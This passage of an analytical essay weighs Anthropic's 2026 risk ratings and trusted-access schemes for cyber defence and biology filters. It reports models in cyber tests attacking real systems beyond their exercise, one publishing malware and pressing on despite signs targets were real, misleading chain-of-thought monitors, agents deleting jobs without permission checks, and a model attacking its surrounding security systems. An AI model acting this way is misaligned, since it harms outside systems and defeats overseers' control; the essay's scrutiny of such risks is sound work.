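METR's objection to the wider argument is more serious, and a better survey would not have resolved it. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate research fully. But a model that can't replace researchers might still make them much faster, and METR pointed out that this could also contribute to the danger.

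METR still agreed with the rating, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any major field of research. Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but this evidence, some of the best for its view, appeared only after the model's release and should have informed the decision to release it. Waiting until after release for such evidence is tolerable when the company can reverse the harm by withdrawing the model, but it would be a bad way to find out whether a model can start an uncontrollable acceleration.

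METR also wrote a second version of its review to account for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found the support inadequate.

METR had recommended that Anthropic report other evidence, including earlier signs of progress. The August report included a more informative test, which measures how often a model can diagnose problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, while Anthropic thinks about 85% would indicate a model that could replace its research staff. The rating for automated research rose from very low to low. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) quotes Anthropic as being "less confident in this assessment" than before. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as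 Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company also believed AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

### Why the misalignment rating rose

A model is *misaligned* when it acts on aims or reasoning that its developer would reject. For most of a year, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from misaligned models as very low. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave that rating to the models of summer 2025. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) kept it for Mythos Preview in April, while accepting that the risk was higher than for earlier models. On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 still described the risk from Fable 5 as very low. Three weeks later, Anthropic raised the rating from very low to low.

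| Danger | February 2026 | August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotage or misalignment | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low, including in retrospect for February |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

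Anthropic raised the misalignment rating after a series of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Testers usually switch off a model's cyber safeguards for these exercises to measure its full ability. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran one exercise 122 times with internet access. ai.rud.is reports that models took unsanctioned action against real targets in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when the August report came out.

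Anthropic found more cases in its own records, eventually counting four. The instructions for these exercises described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected, and they broke into real systems. In the case that worries Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

On 30 July, Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation, but it later withdrew that explanation. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model generally carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two kinds of misalignment: reasoning biased towards whatever allowed the task to continue, and recklessness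 about harm. Its tests before release had not shown that the problem was this severe.

This is less alarming than it could be, because each run involved a single copy of a model trying to complete its assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no attempts to hide evidence and no goals beyond the task. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and its newer blocking monitors reliably catch it. But later models still show the behaviour. In a simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

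Anthropic believed that its formal arguments would probably still support a rating of very low, but raised the rating because it had become less certain of them. That was sensible, since the chance that an argument is wrong can matter more than the risk estimated from it. Mowshowitz is inclined to rate the risk higher still, as medium. He also doubts that anyone has a strict definition of these labels, which makes the disagreement hard to settle. If "very low" could mean anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the benefits needed to offset the risk could differ by a factor of a hundred.

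Anthropic kept the rating at low in the later system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again citing uncertainty after the incidents. It also kept its low rating for the risk from automated research and reported that METR's tests were consistent with that rating.

### Failures of safety process

Anthropic's case for low misalignment risk assumes that the company would notice dangerous behaviour. Much of its monitoring depends on reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. If training rewards a model partly for how that reasoning looks, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable even when it is about to do something dangerous.

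Anthropic accidentally exposed its models' reasoning to the reward calculation in several training runs. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's estimates of the share of training episodes affected, which range from 0.2% for Opus 4.6 to 5.1% for Mythos Preview. The estimate for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 2.7%. More than once, the company believed it had removed almost all the causes and then found others. The post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that after an earlier error of this kind, Anthropic should have changed its development process to prevent another.

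The August report disclosed other mistakes:

- Anthropic trained several models on transcripts of AI systems pretending to be aligned, which it had meant to exclude. The filters had been wrongly set for several generations of models.
- A programming error taught an early version of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to engage in bad behaviour that it was only supposed to report. Anthropic restarted the training from an earlier point.
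- An employee's AI agents ran without monitoring or the usual permission checks on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic noticed only after one of them had deleted a large number of other jobs.

Contractors had also used Anthropic's models without biological filters for eleven months. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, in The Next Web, calls this the most serious failure in the report.

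None of these mistakes caused a catastrophe, and Anthropic fixed several of them promptly, but they are still evidence about how reliable its estimates are. Anthropic argues, in part, that a model would have to misbehave repeatedly to do catastrophic harm, so monitoring should catch at least one attempt. But ai.rud.is points out that the cyber incidents behind the new rating all occurred in a category of traffic that Anthropic's monitors sampled at a rate of only 0.2%. At that rate, a monitor needs about 350 independent opportunities for an even chance of sampling at least one attempt. A run that lasts many hours may provide that many, but a short one will not. Monitors can also miss misbehaviour in the traffic they do sample. The newer monitors Anthropic tried out, which read the chain of thought, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning misled them into treating the targets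 as simulated.

In April, Anthropic admitted to errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It judged its standard of rigour safe enough for Mythos Preview but warned that the same standard would be insufficient for more capable models. By August it was using a more capable model internally and was still finding the same kinds of errors.

### Judging its own case

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic obviously can't be objective about whether its own work passes a cost-benefit test. The conflict of interest is unusually direct, because the main benefit in the determination is that Anthropic stays at the frontier, which is also how it makes its money. Its staff could be honest and still find that argument more persuasive than an outsider would.

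Anthropic has made at least two important corrections to past judgements, and they offer some evidence of bias. It decided that the risk from known chemical and biological weapons had already been low rather than very low in February, and that the July incidents were worse than it had first reported. Both original judgements erred in Anthropic's favour. These corrections are more informative than the rise in the ratings, which proves little by itself because the models became more capable between February and August. But two cases are not enough to prove a pattern, and Anthropic also rated misalignment higher than its own arguments required, which is evidence against bias.

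Anthropic's best reply to its critics is that it disclosed so much. It published many embarrassing facts that nobody had forced it to reveal, and critics used them to argue for higher ratings. A company that wanted only to reassure people would have written a shorter document. Mowshowitz was sceptical of Risk Reports at first but came to admire them for this openness.

Readers still see only what Anthropic chooses to publish. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic withheld known weaknesses in its monitoring and the caveats on six of its ten listed security controls. Anthropic has good reasons to hide such details from attackers. It has addressed part of the problem by showing the redacted passages to an internal team. It also planned to show them to some outside reviewers and have them comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

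Outside review has been more valuable than disclosure alone. METR found and published faults in the February argument, and the British institute's tests exposed behaviour that Anthropic's own audits had not predicted. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents in its own records. Under the agreement, METR initially has eight weeks, can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and can interview employees who may share confidential information. But neither METR review covers the risk-benefit determination, because the February review covered only automated research and the new investigation concerns only the four incidents.

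The Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to ask for a broader review since April 2026. Anthropic's policy also lets the trust approve the choice of reviewers and requires the company to brief it regularly. The trust had not requested a review of the August report when it came out. The report raised a risk rating and described several failures of safety process, which seem like strong reasons to request one. Mowshowitz thinks the trust should at least do so next time.

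Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has met its safety goals. In October, it announced that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of a goal to prototype its main systems under extreme security. It had built test environments and explored how to disconnect systems from outside networks, but had not focused on matching physical security. That may have been sensible, but an independent reviewer might still have recorded the goal as partly met. Such a reviewer could also have questioned the determination by asking how much of the claimed benefit Anthropic would lose if it spent a few more months on safeguards.

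## Cybersecurity: giving defenders powerful models first

The cybersecurity benefit is the easiest to check of those Anthropic listed in August. The company held Claude Mythos Preview back from the public in April 2026 so that selected organisations could repair their software before attackers had anything as capable. If that worked, there should be a record of flaws that defenders fixed in time.

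Cybersecurity is probably the best case for giving some people early access to a dangerous model. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the finder wants to repair it or break in, so a filter that stops attackers from looking also stops defenders. But defenders gain a lasting benefit from going first, because once a machine has the fix for a flaw, attackers can't use that flaw against it, however good their models later become.

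The advantage has limits. Programmers keep writing new code with new flaws. A fix also protects only the machines whose owners install it, and attackers can study it to find the flaw in the others.

### Who got Mythos Preview

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders, on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software, which is code that anyone can read and reuse.

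Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, wrote that day that Anthropic had restricted the model because it thought the industry needed time to prepare. In its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic added that no AI developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model.

On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Most such attacks would fall well short of a catastrophe in the sense used here, but a long failure of power or water across a large country might not.

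The public got Fable 5 later in June, with filters on cybersecurity. After those filters were bypassed, export controls also cut defenders off from Mythos 5, until the US government let Anthropic restore access for some American organisations. Security teams can now apply for the latest version through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. It costs $8 per million input tokens (fragments of text), compared with $25 for the preview, so price excludes fewer defenders than before.

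Anthropic therefore weakened its safeguards for about 200 organisations by June and kept strong ones for everyone else. This supports trusted access, but not releasing the same model to the public without filters, because attackers would have received it on the same day as defenders.

### OpenAI's tiers and the delay to Astra

OpenAI runs a similar scheme, in which it checks who defenders are and its filters then block their requests less often. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI reorganised the scheme in August, when many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

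Daybreak now has two levels of access. Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends for most defenders, removes the outer filters from the company's general models. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results on a set of advanced requests of the kind that both security testers and attackers make. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol model completed 1.5% of them, the same model with Blue access completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

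Blue may be enough for reviewing code and finding flaws, which OpenAI designed it to support. But a defender who needs to prove that a flaw is dangerous, perhaps to persuade a busy programmer to fix it, gains almost nothing from Blue on requests like these. The case for a less restricted tier depends on this kind of defensive work, which the strong safeguards block.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, its highest danger level, in its unreleased model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use in which the model acted as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a leading developer had committed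 to slowing work on one of its own models over cyber risk.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later. The release came 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI had not given a launch date beforehand, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time was delay.

The public version came with strong cyber safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also has filters and monitoring as a backup when the model doesn't refuse. It expected the safeguards to interfere with legitimate work, including defence, more than it ultimately wants. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first, and Daybreak Blue users were to get them next.

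Less restricted models can also be dangerous when customers are honest. The models that broke into real systems during the summer's tests were doing exercises set by testers. OpenAI later built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. Sol was the base for GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model OpenAI gave to vetted defenders in August. OpenAI advises customers to keep such models in isolated environments and review their actions, but an honest but careless customer could still cause harm.

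Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees selling cyber defence as a critical revenue stream. This gives OpenAI a commercial reason to believe that wide access for defenders makes everyone safer, which is another reason to check that claim against the record.

### How long the head start lasts

The benefit of giving defenders a model first depends on a race between two periods. One is the head start:

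head start = date attackers get a similar model − date defenders got theirs

Defenders also need time to find a flaw, confirm it, write a fix and get people to install it. If this takes longer than their head start, machines will still be exposed when attackers catch up.

Attackers might get a similar model through an unfiltered public release, stolen access, or an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The defenders' head start ends as soon as attackers get one by any of these routes. Holding back one company's model for a year achieves little if an equally capable open-weight model appears after six months.

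The research group Epoch AI estimated on 16 October, on its *Open-weight models* page, that open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag for recent models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

Glasswing's head start, counted from 7 April, would end between early October and early November 2026 by Epoch's estimate, and could end as early as August by the British range. These dates are rough because the lag is measured across several models and Mythos Preview may have been an unusually large advance. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. A hostile state could also have its own capable model that no outsider has tested.

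*Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, from the security newsletter Risky Business, argues that progress in open-weight models has made the debate over restricting Mythos irrelevant. That goes too far if open-weight models still lag by half a year, because defenders can fix a great deal in that time. But it is a good argument against expecting restrictions to work for much longer than that.

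In a hypothetical case, defenders need a month to find a flaw, two months to confirm and report it, two weeks to write the fix and two months to install it. That takes five and a half months, so a head start of six and a half months leaves a month to spare. If confirming and reporting the flaw takes four months instead of two because of a backlog, the fix arrives a month too late. A better model might find the flaw in a day instead of a month, but it wouldn't shorten the backlog. Getting users to install fixes in two weeks instead of two months would help as much as another six weeks of head start.

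Publishing a fix also gives attackers a short time to exploit the flaw before users receive the update. They can compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong, which is easier than discovering the flaw themselves. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM 5.3, a model from a Chinese open-weight family, turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A lag of six months gives defenders no protection against such attacks, because existing open-weight models can already produce them.

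### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic publishes running totals for the open-source part of its work. The May figures below come from its update and from a copy of its dashboard that the security project Openwall (2026) posted to a mailing list. The November figures come from the current dashboard, Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
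| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |

Although the share of reported flaws with a fix doubled, the number without one tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic stopped reporting flaws. Epoch's estimate suggests that defenders' head start was running out at about the same time, when roughly seven in eight reported flaws were still unfixed.

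The totals make the situation look somewhat worse than it is. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without an independent check, so some will be false alarms. Anthropic also misses some fixes that maintainers release without announcing them. Maintainers seem to fix serious flaws sooner, too. As of May, they had fixed 14% of the flaws that Anthropic counted as high or critical severity, compared with 6% overall.

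Anthropic reported that serious flaws took two weeks on average to fix, but at the time maintainers had fixed only 75 of 530. If the average covers only the fixed flaws, it leaves out those that were taking longer. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write fixes, so more reports wouldn't have made anyone safer at that point.

Companies repairing their own code did much better. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. This is the best evidence that the restricted model did something an ordinary one could not, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. Together, the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, but Anthropic did not give a total for how many they fixed.

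Publicly available models can do some of this work too. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses, customers used it with one such model, Claude Opus 4.7, to fix over 2,100 flaws. Those fixes don't count in favour of a less restricted model. Comparing this total with the 97 open-source fixes is unfair to Mythos Preview, because the businesses controlled their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. But the gap suggests that having staff to make repairs mattered more than having the most powerful model.

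In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) was suspicious of the early results, complaining that almost none of the flaws had fixes and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic had a fair reason for secrecy, since the industry's convention is to keep a flaw private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix. Anthropic publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding in advance, so outsiders can later check that it hasn't changed the details.

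The first checks found discrepancies in Anthropic's records. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared those records with each other. The dashboard listed 421 fixed flaws, but the detailed ledger listed only 202. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but these comparisons use Anthropic's own data. Anthropic later acknowledged in *About this dashboard* (2026) that many reported findings were duplicates and removed them from the November totals.

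OpenAI's smaller project gives maintainers a tested fix along with the report. Its *Daybreak* page lists 1,885 issues across 65 open-source projects, 661 finished fixes and 458 that maintainers had accepted. The accepted fixes amount to 24% of the issues, some of which nobody had yet confirmed. The two companies count differently and chose different projects, so this figure is only loosely comparable to Anthropic's 12%. Still, it makes sense that maintainers short of time would rather check a fix than write one.

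Even a complete list of fixes wouldn't show how far the risk fell. Imagine a program with ten dangerous flaws, and an attacker whose model has a 30% chance of finding each. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97%

Fixing one flaw in ten, close to the share fixed in Anthropic's November figures, lowers this only to 96%, while fixing nine lowers it to 30%. Most of the benefit comes from the last few repairs, so thorough work on a few essential programs could reduce risk more than the same number of fixes spread over 680 projects.

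Both companies also track flaws only until a maintainer releases or accepts a fix, and Anthropic warns that this doesn't mean people have widely installed it. A better test would be to run the best open-weight models each month against the versions of important software that people actually use, and count the serious flaws they find. If the number fell while the models improved, defenders would be winning.

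### The PHP flaws

In October 2026 defenders had to repair two dangerous flaws quickly. PHP is a programming language behind about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, explains that researchers noticed bugs in PHP in 2024, but the maintainers did not fix them because nobody could turn them into an attack. In early August 2026 the security firm Calif found a way to do so with help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

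According to Pearlman (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, a small group then worked in secret for about ten weeks. The repair changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. Before the planned announcement, identifying numbers for the flaws appeared on forums, and Calif accidentally published a video of its own attack. PHP's maintainers released the fixes early, on 21 October.

Attackers may already have known about the flaw. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that the first attempted attacks came on 17 October and that activity became widespread soon after the release. In late October, however, the security commentator Adrian Sanabria knew of successful attacks on decoy servers, which researchers set up to attract attackers, but of no breaches of real organisations. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain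 elusive* gave a similar account.

Later coverage disagreed about how bad the attack had been. On 30 October, Whittaker judged that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacking. Five days later, Ferreira (2026) published *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, with a headline that described the attack as ravaging servers, which doesn't fit the other accounts. By 3 December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

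This is a partial success for defenders. If Epoch's lag applies to GPT-5.6 Sol, open-weight models might have matched Calif's work by February or March 2027. A fix in October would then have given people about four months to install it. The leak removed that margin against anyone who could learn from the published details, and the emergency release put defenders in a race they had hoped to avoid.

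Luck probably played a large part in the outcome. Sanabria noted that the flaws were very hard to use and that none of the public attack programs seemed to work, though he expected somebody to succeed eventually. The lack of mass attacks in the first weeks therefore doesn't show that installing the fixes prevented such attacks, but it did give people more time to install the fixes.

AI also created part of the danger it helped remove, because the bugs had been harmless in practice for two years while nobody knew how to exploit them. Whether Calif's work lowered the risk depends on whether attackers would soon have found the same method. That seems likely given how quickly models are improving, and it seems better that a firm that told the maintainers found it first. Calif's work did not require a general release with weaker safeguards. OpenAI funds some of Calif's open-source work, so Calif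 is an obvious candidate for trusted access.

### Leaked access, missing defenders and old machines

Wider access makes a leak more likely. If each organisation had a 0.1% yearly chance of letting an attacker use its account, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200 and 63% with 1,000. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. At that scale, leaks are close to certain unless the controls are far better than in this example.

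OpenAI checks identities, monitors use and, since September, requires individual users to have a physical security key. Anthropic normally keeps records of Mythos use for 30 days to look for misuse, although some existing customers can opt out. Stolen access is less serious than stolen or published weights because a company can close a leaked account, but an attacker might do a lot of damage in the days before anyone notices.

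A narrow programme has the opposite problem, because it leaves most defenders out. In April, large technology companies had Mythos Preview but a small town's water utility did not. This matters less when the town buys its software from a company in the programme, since one repair can protect thousands of customers. It matters more for systems that organisations write or configure themselves. OpenAI is offering $1 billion of subsidised access over six months to local governments, community banks, charities and others. That won't help much where nobody has time to use the access, so a utility with one technician may need a second technician more than a better model.

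Some machines never get fixes. Sanabria points out that PHP also runs on twelve-year-old home routers and office equipment that nobody thinks of as a web server. Publishing a fix can put these machines at greater risk, because attackers can learn about the flaw from the fix. Suppose 100 machines have a secret flaw that attackers have a 10% chance of discovering within a year, so an average of ten machines are exposed. Now suppose defenders find the flaw first and publish a fix, which 80 owners install. If attackers have a 90% chance of learning the flaw from the fix, an average of 18 of the 20 unpatched machines are exposed.

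With these figures, finding and fixing the flaw lowers total exposure only if attackers had more than an 18% chance of discovering it anyway. Better open-weight models raise that chance, which strengthens the case for early repair. Getting more owners to install the fix also strengthens the case. If 95 of the 100 did, the threshold would fall to 4.5%. Sanabria advises keeping the unpatched machines off untrusted networks so that an attacker who knows the flaw can't reach them.

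## Biology: filters, exemptions and research forgone

Defending against a pathogen takes longer than fixing software. After scientists identify a dangerous pathogen, they still have to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine, then persuade people to take it. In its February risk report, Anthropic found it hard to see how AI-assisted countermeasures could outweigh AI-assisted risks from biological weapons, and contrasted this with cyberattacks. If Anthropic is right, giving everyone a more helpful biology model would help attackers more than defenders. The case for weaker safeguards would then have to rest on protective research that filters block and trusted access doesn't cover.

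### How the filters work

Anthropic first switched on its biological filters in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It calls this a precaution, since its tests could no longer rule out that the model would give serious help with weapons.

In a plan from October 2024, Anthropic described four layers of safeguards. Access controls determine which users get which filters. Classifiers score each request and answer, updating the score as the model writes so they can stop an answer partway through. Slower monitors check conversations afterwards. A model that needs little compute flags suspicious ones for a more capable model to examine. The last layer is a search for jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its safeguards, and engineers retrain the filters against any they find.

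Anthropic based the design on its expectation that a non-expert would need dozens of answers, spread over weeks or months, to make a biological weapon. It therefore worries most about "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many questions without making the answers worse. Between May 2025 and February 2026 it learned of no public universal jailbreak that beat its filters, though it took longer than it had hoped to fix the ones its testers found privately.

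If attackers do need sustained help, even a filter that misses half of all dangerous requests protects people well. An attacker who asks 30 separate questions has about one chance in a billion of never triggering it, while an attacker who needs only one answer gets it half the time. Mowshowitz thinks the second attacker is realistic, because a group may be stuck on one problem that a single conversation could solve. Anthropic accepts that it can't be confident about this. The one-in-a-billion figure also applies only if the filter's chance of catching each question is independent of the others, but a universal jailbreak that beats the filter once will probably beat it thirty times.

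### Where to set the threshold

A classifier scores each request, and the developer chooses a threshold and blocks requests that score above it. In an invented example, users send a million biology requests, of which 100 are dangerous.

| Threshold | Dangerous requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 1 | 100,000 |
| Moderate | 5 | 10,000 |
| Loose | 20 | 1,000 |

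Moving from the strict filter to the moderate one frees 90,000 legitimate requests and lets four more dangerous ones through, or 22,500 freed for each one missed. Moving from moderate to loose frees only 600 for each one missed. Loosening a very blunt filter therefore frees far more legitimate requests per missed dangerous one at first than it does later. The strict filter blocks about a thousand legitimate requests for every dangerous one because dangerous requests are so rare, so a high proportion of false alarms doesn't prove that the filter is badly made.

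How much unblocking requests reduces catastrophic risk depends on how many of them come from people working on vaccines, treatments or pathogen detection.

Anthropic's 85% cut in Fable's biology fallbacks could come from a better classifier, which can reduce both kinds of error at once, or from a looser threshold, which reduces one kind but increases the other. Since Fable had blocked almost every biology question at launch, the cut implies that very roughly one in seven still goes to the weaker model. To judge the change, outsiders would need to know the share of legitimate professional requests that Fable still diverts, and the share of dangerous requests it missed before and after the retraining.

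### What the filters have cost research

Mowshowitz calls the filters on Anthropic's strongest models "draconian". At least one developer of software for biomedical researchers has complained online that Anthropic and OpenAI are holding back beneficial work, though the developer accepts that the AI abilities this work needs are also dangerous. The complaint is hard to dispute, because Anthropic itself has said that Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology.

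It is much harder to show that filters have delayed a vaccine or a biodefence project, and nobody appears to have published such a case. There is some reason to think any delay so far has been small. According to Mowshowitz, the biotechnology estimates in Anthropic's August report were that language models weren't yet changing the development cycle much, because physical work sets the pace. If an unfiltered model barely speeds up a process, a filter can't be slowing it by much. Mowshowitz suspects that people in the field underestimate how much the models will change their work, in which case filters will slow research more in future.

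Filtered models also help biologists a good deal. Anthropic mentions Benchling, which uses Claude to help researchers structure their data, and Biomni, which uses it to speed up analysis and automate the design of experiments. These uses suggest that defenders still benefit from models with filters, but they don't show how much more a vaccine team could do with Mythos.

Anthropic is already deciding which laboratories get exemptions, so it could test whether exemptions speed up research. It could compare laboratories it approves early with similar ones still waiting, and record how long each takes to reach a fixed goal, such as a vaccine candidate ready for animal tests. If the exempt laboratories were no faster, the biodefence argument for loosening filters would be very weak.

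### Exemptions for vetted researchers

In biology, trusted access takes the form of exemptions from the filters. Anthropic proposed in its 2024 plan to judge applicants on their trustworthiness and how beneficial their work was. Its current policy still combines filters with exemptions for trusted users.

An attacker could get approved under false pretences or steal an approved laboratory's credentials. In February, Anthropic considered this unlikely, "though not implausible". It monitors exempt customers, looks for leaked credentials and sets security requirements. It expects to grant more exemptions over time.

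Vetting works best against the least capable attackers, because someone with no laboratory and no publications will struggle to pass as a vaccine institute. But the novel-weapons threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns more capable attackers, such as a programme with millions of dollars and staff with recent PhDs from leading universities. Such a team might look much like a legitimate applicant, and a government could hide one inside a genuine research institute. If a model crosses that threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its filters to more kinds of work. More honest biologists would then need exemptions, and the attackers best able to obtain them would also be the most worrying.

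State programmes are a real concern. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse, including biological misuse, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, according to WDBO, someone asked Claude for help making a virus more harmful. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, called its findings "chilling" examples of state-sponsored activity, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

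Only one of these cases, an attempt to copy a model, involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. That is a mildly encouraging sign for the stricter filters and the vetting, but those models had been available for only a few months, and the report covers only misuse that Anthropic noticed.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The danger from novices depends on whether AI helps them in the laboratory as much as it does in written tests. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless laboratory virus as a stand-in. Half the participants had only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and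 OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed the three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The difference on the core tasks was far from statistically significant, and the difference in growing cells narrowly missed significance. But people with AI grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

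AI was less useful than its test scores suggested. Models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices had trouble noticing these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less.

But the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

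GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models a scenario in which AI makes an extra 10% of science graduates able to produce a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also lets them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. At the top of the trial's statistical range, AI would have raised completion of the core tasks from 6.6% to about 17%, an increase of more than ten percentage points. Although the trial's best estimate is close to zero, it therefore can't exclude an effect as large as the one GovAI considers dangerous.

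The comparison is loose because the trial was easier than an attack in some ways and harder in others. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory, simplified some tasks and didn't ask anyone to obtain materials or join the steps together. But participants had eight weeks, couldn't study the tasks at home and worked for hourly pay and a bonus, whereas a determined attacker might keep trying for years.

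In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that the need for *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text, may be less of a barrier to laboratory work than many people assume. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to build an explosive. But one success doesn't show how many others tried and failed, and making explosives is different from working with viruses. The trial supports their argument better, because growing cells is supposed to depend on tacit knowledge, yet more than half the novices managed it with only the internet for help, far more than the researchers had expected.

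### Experts and later models

A trial of novices can't show how much AI helps experts, who know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues suggest that this expertise is one reason trained researchers report real benefits while novices gained so little.

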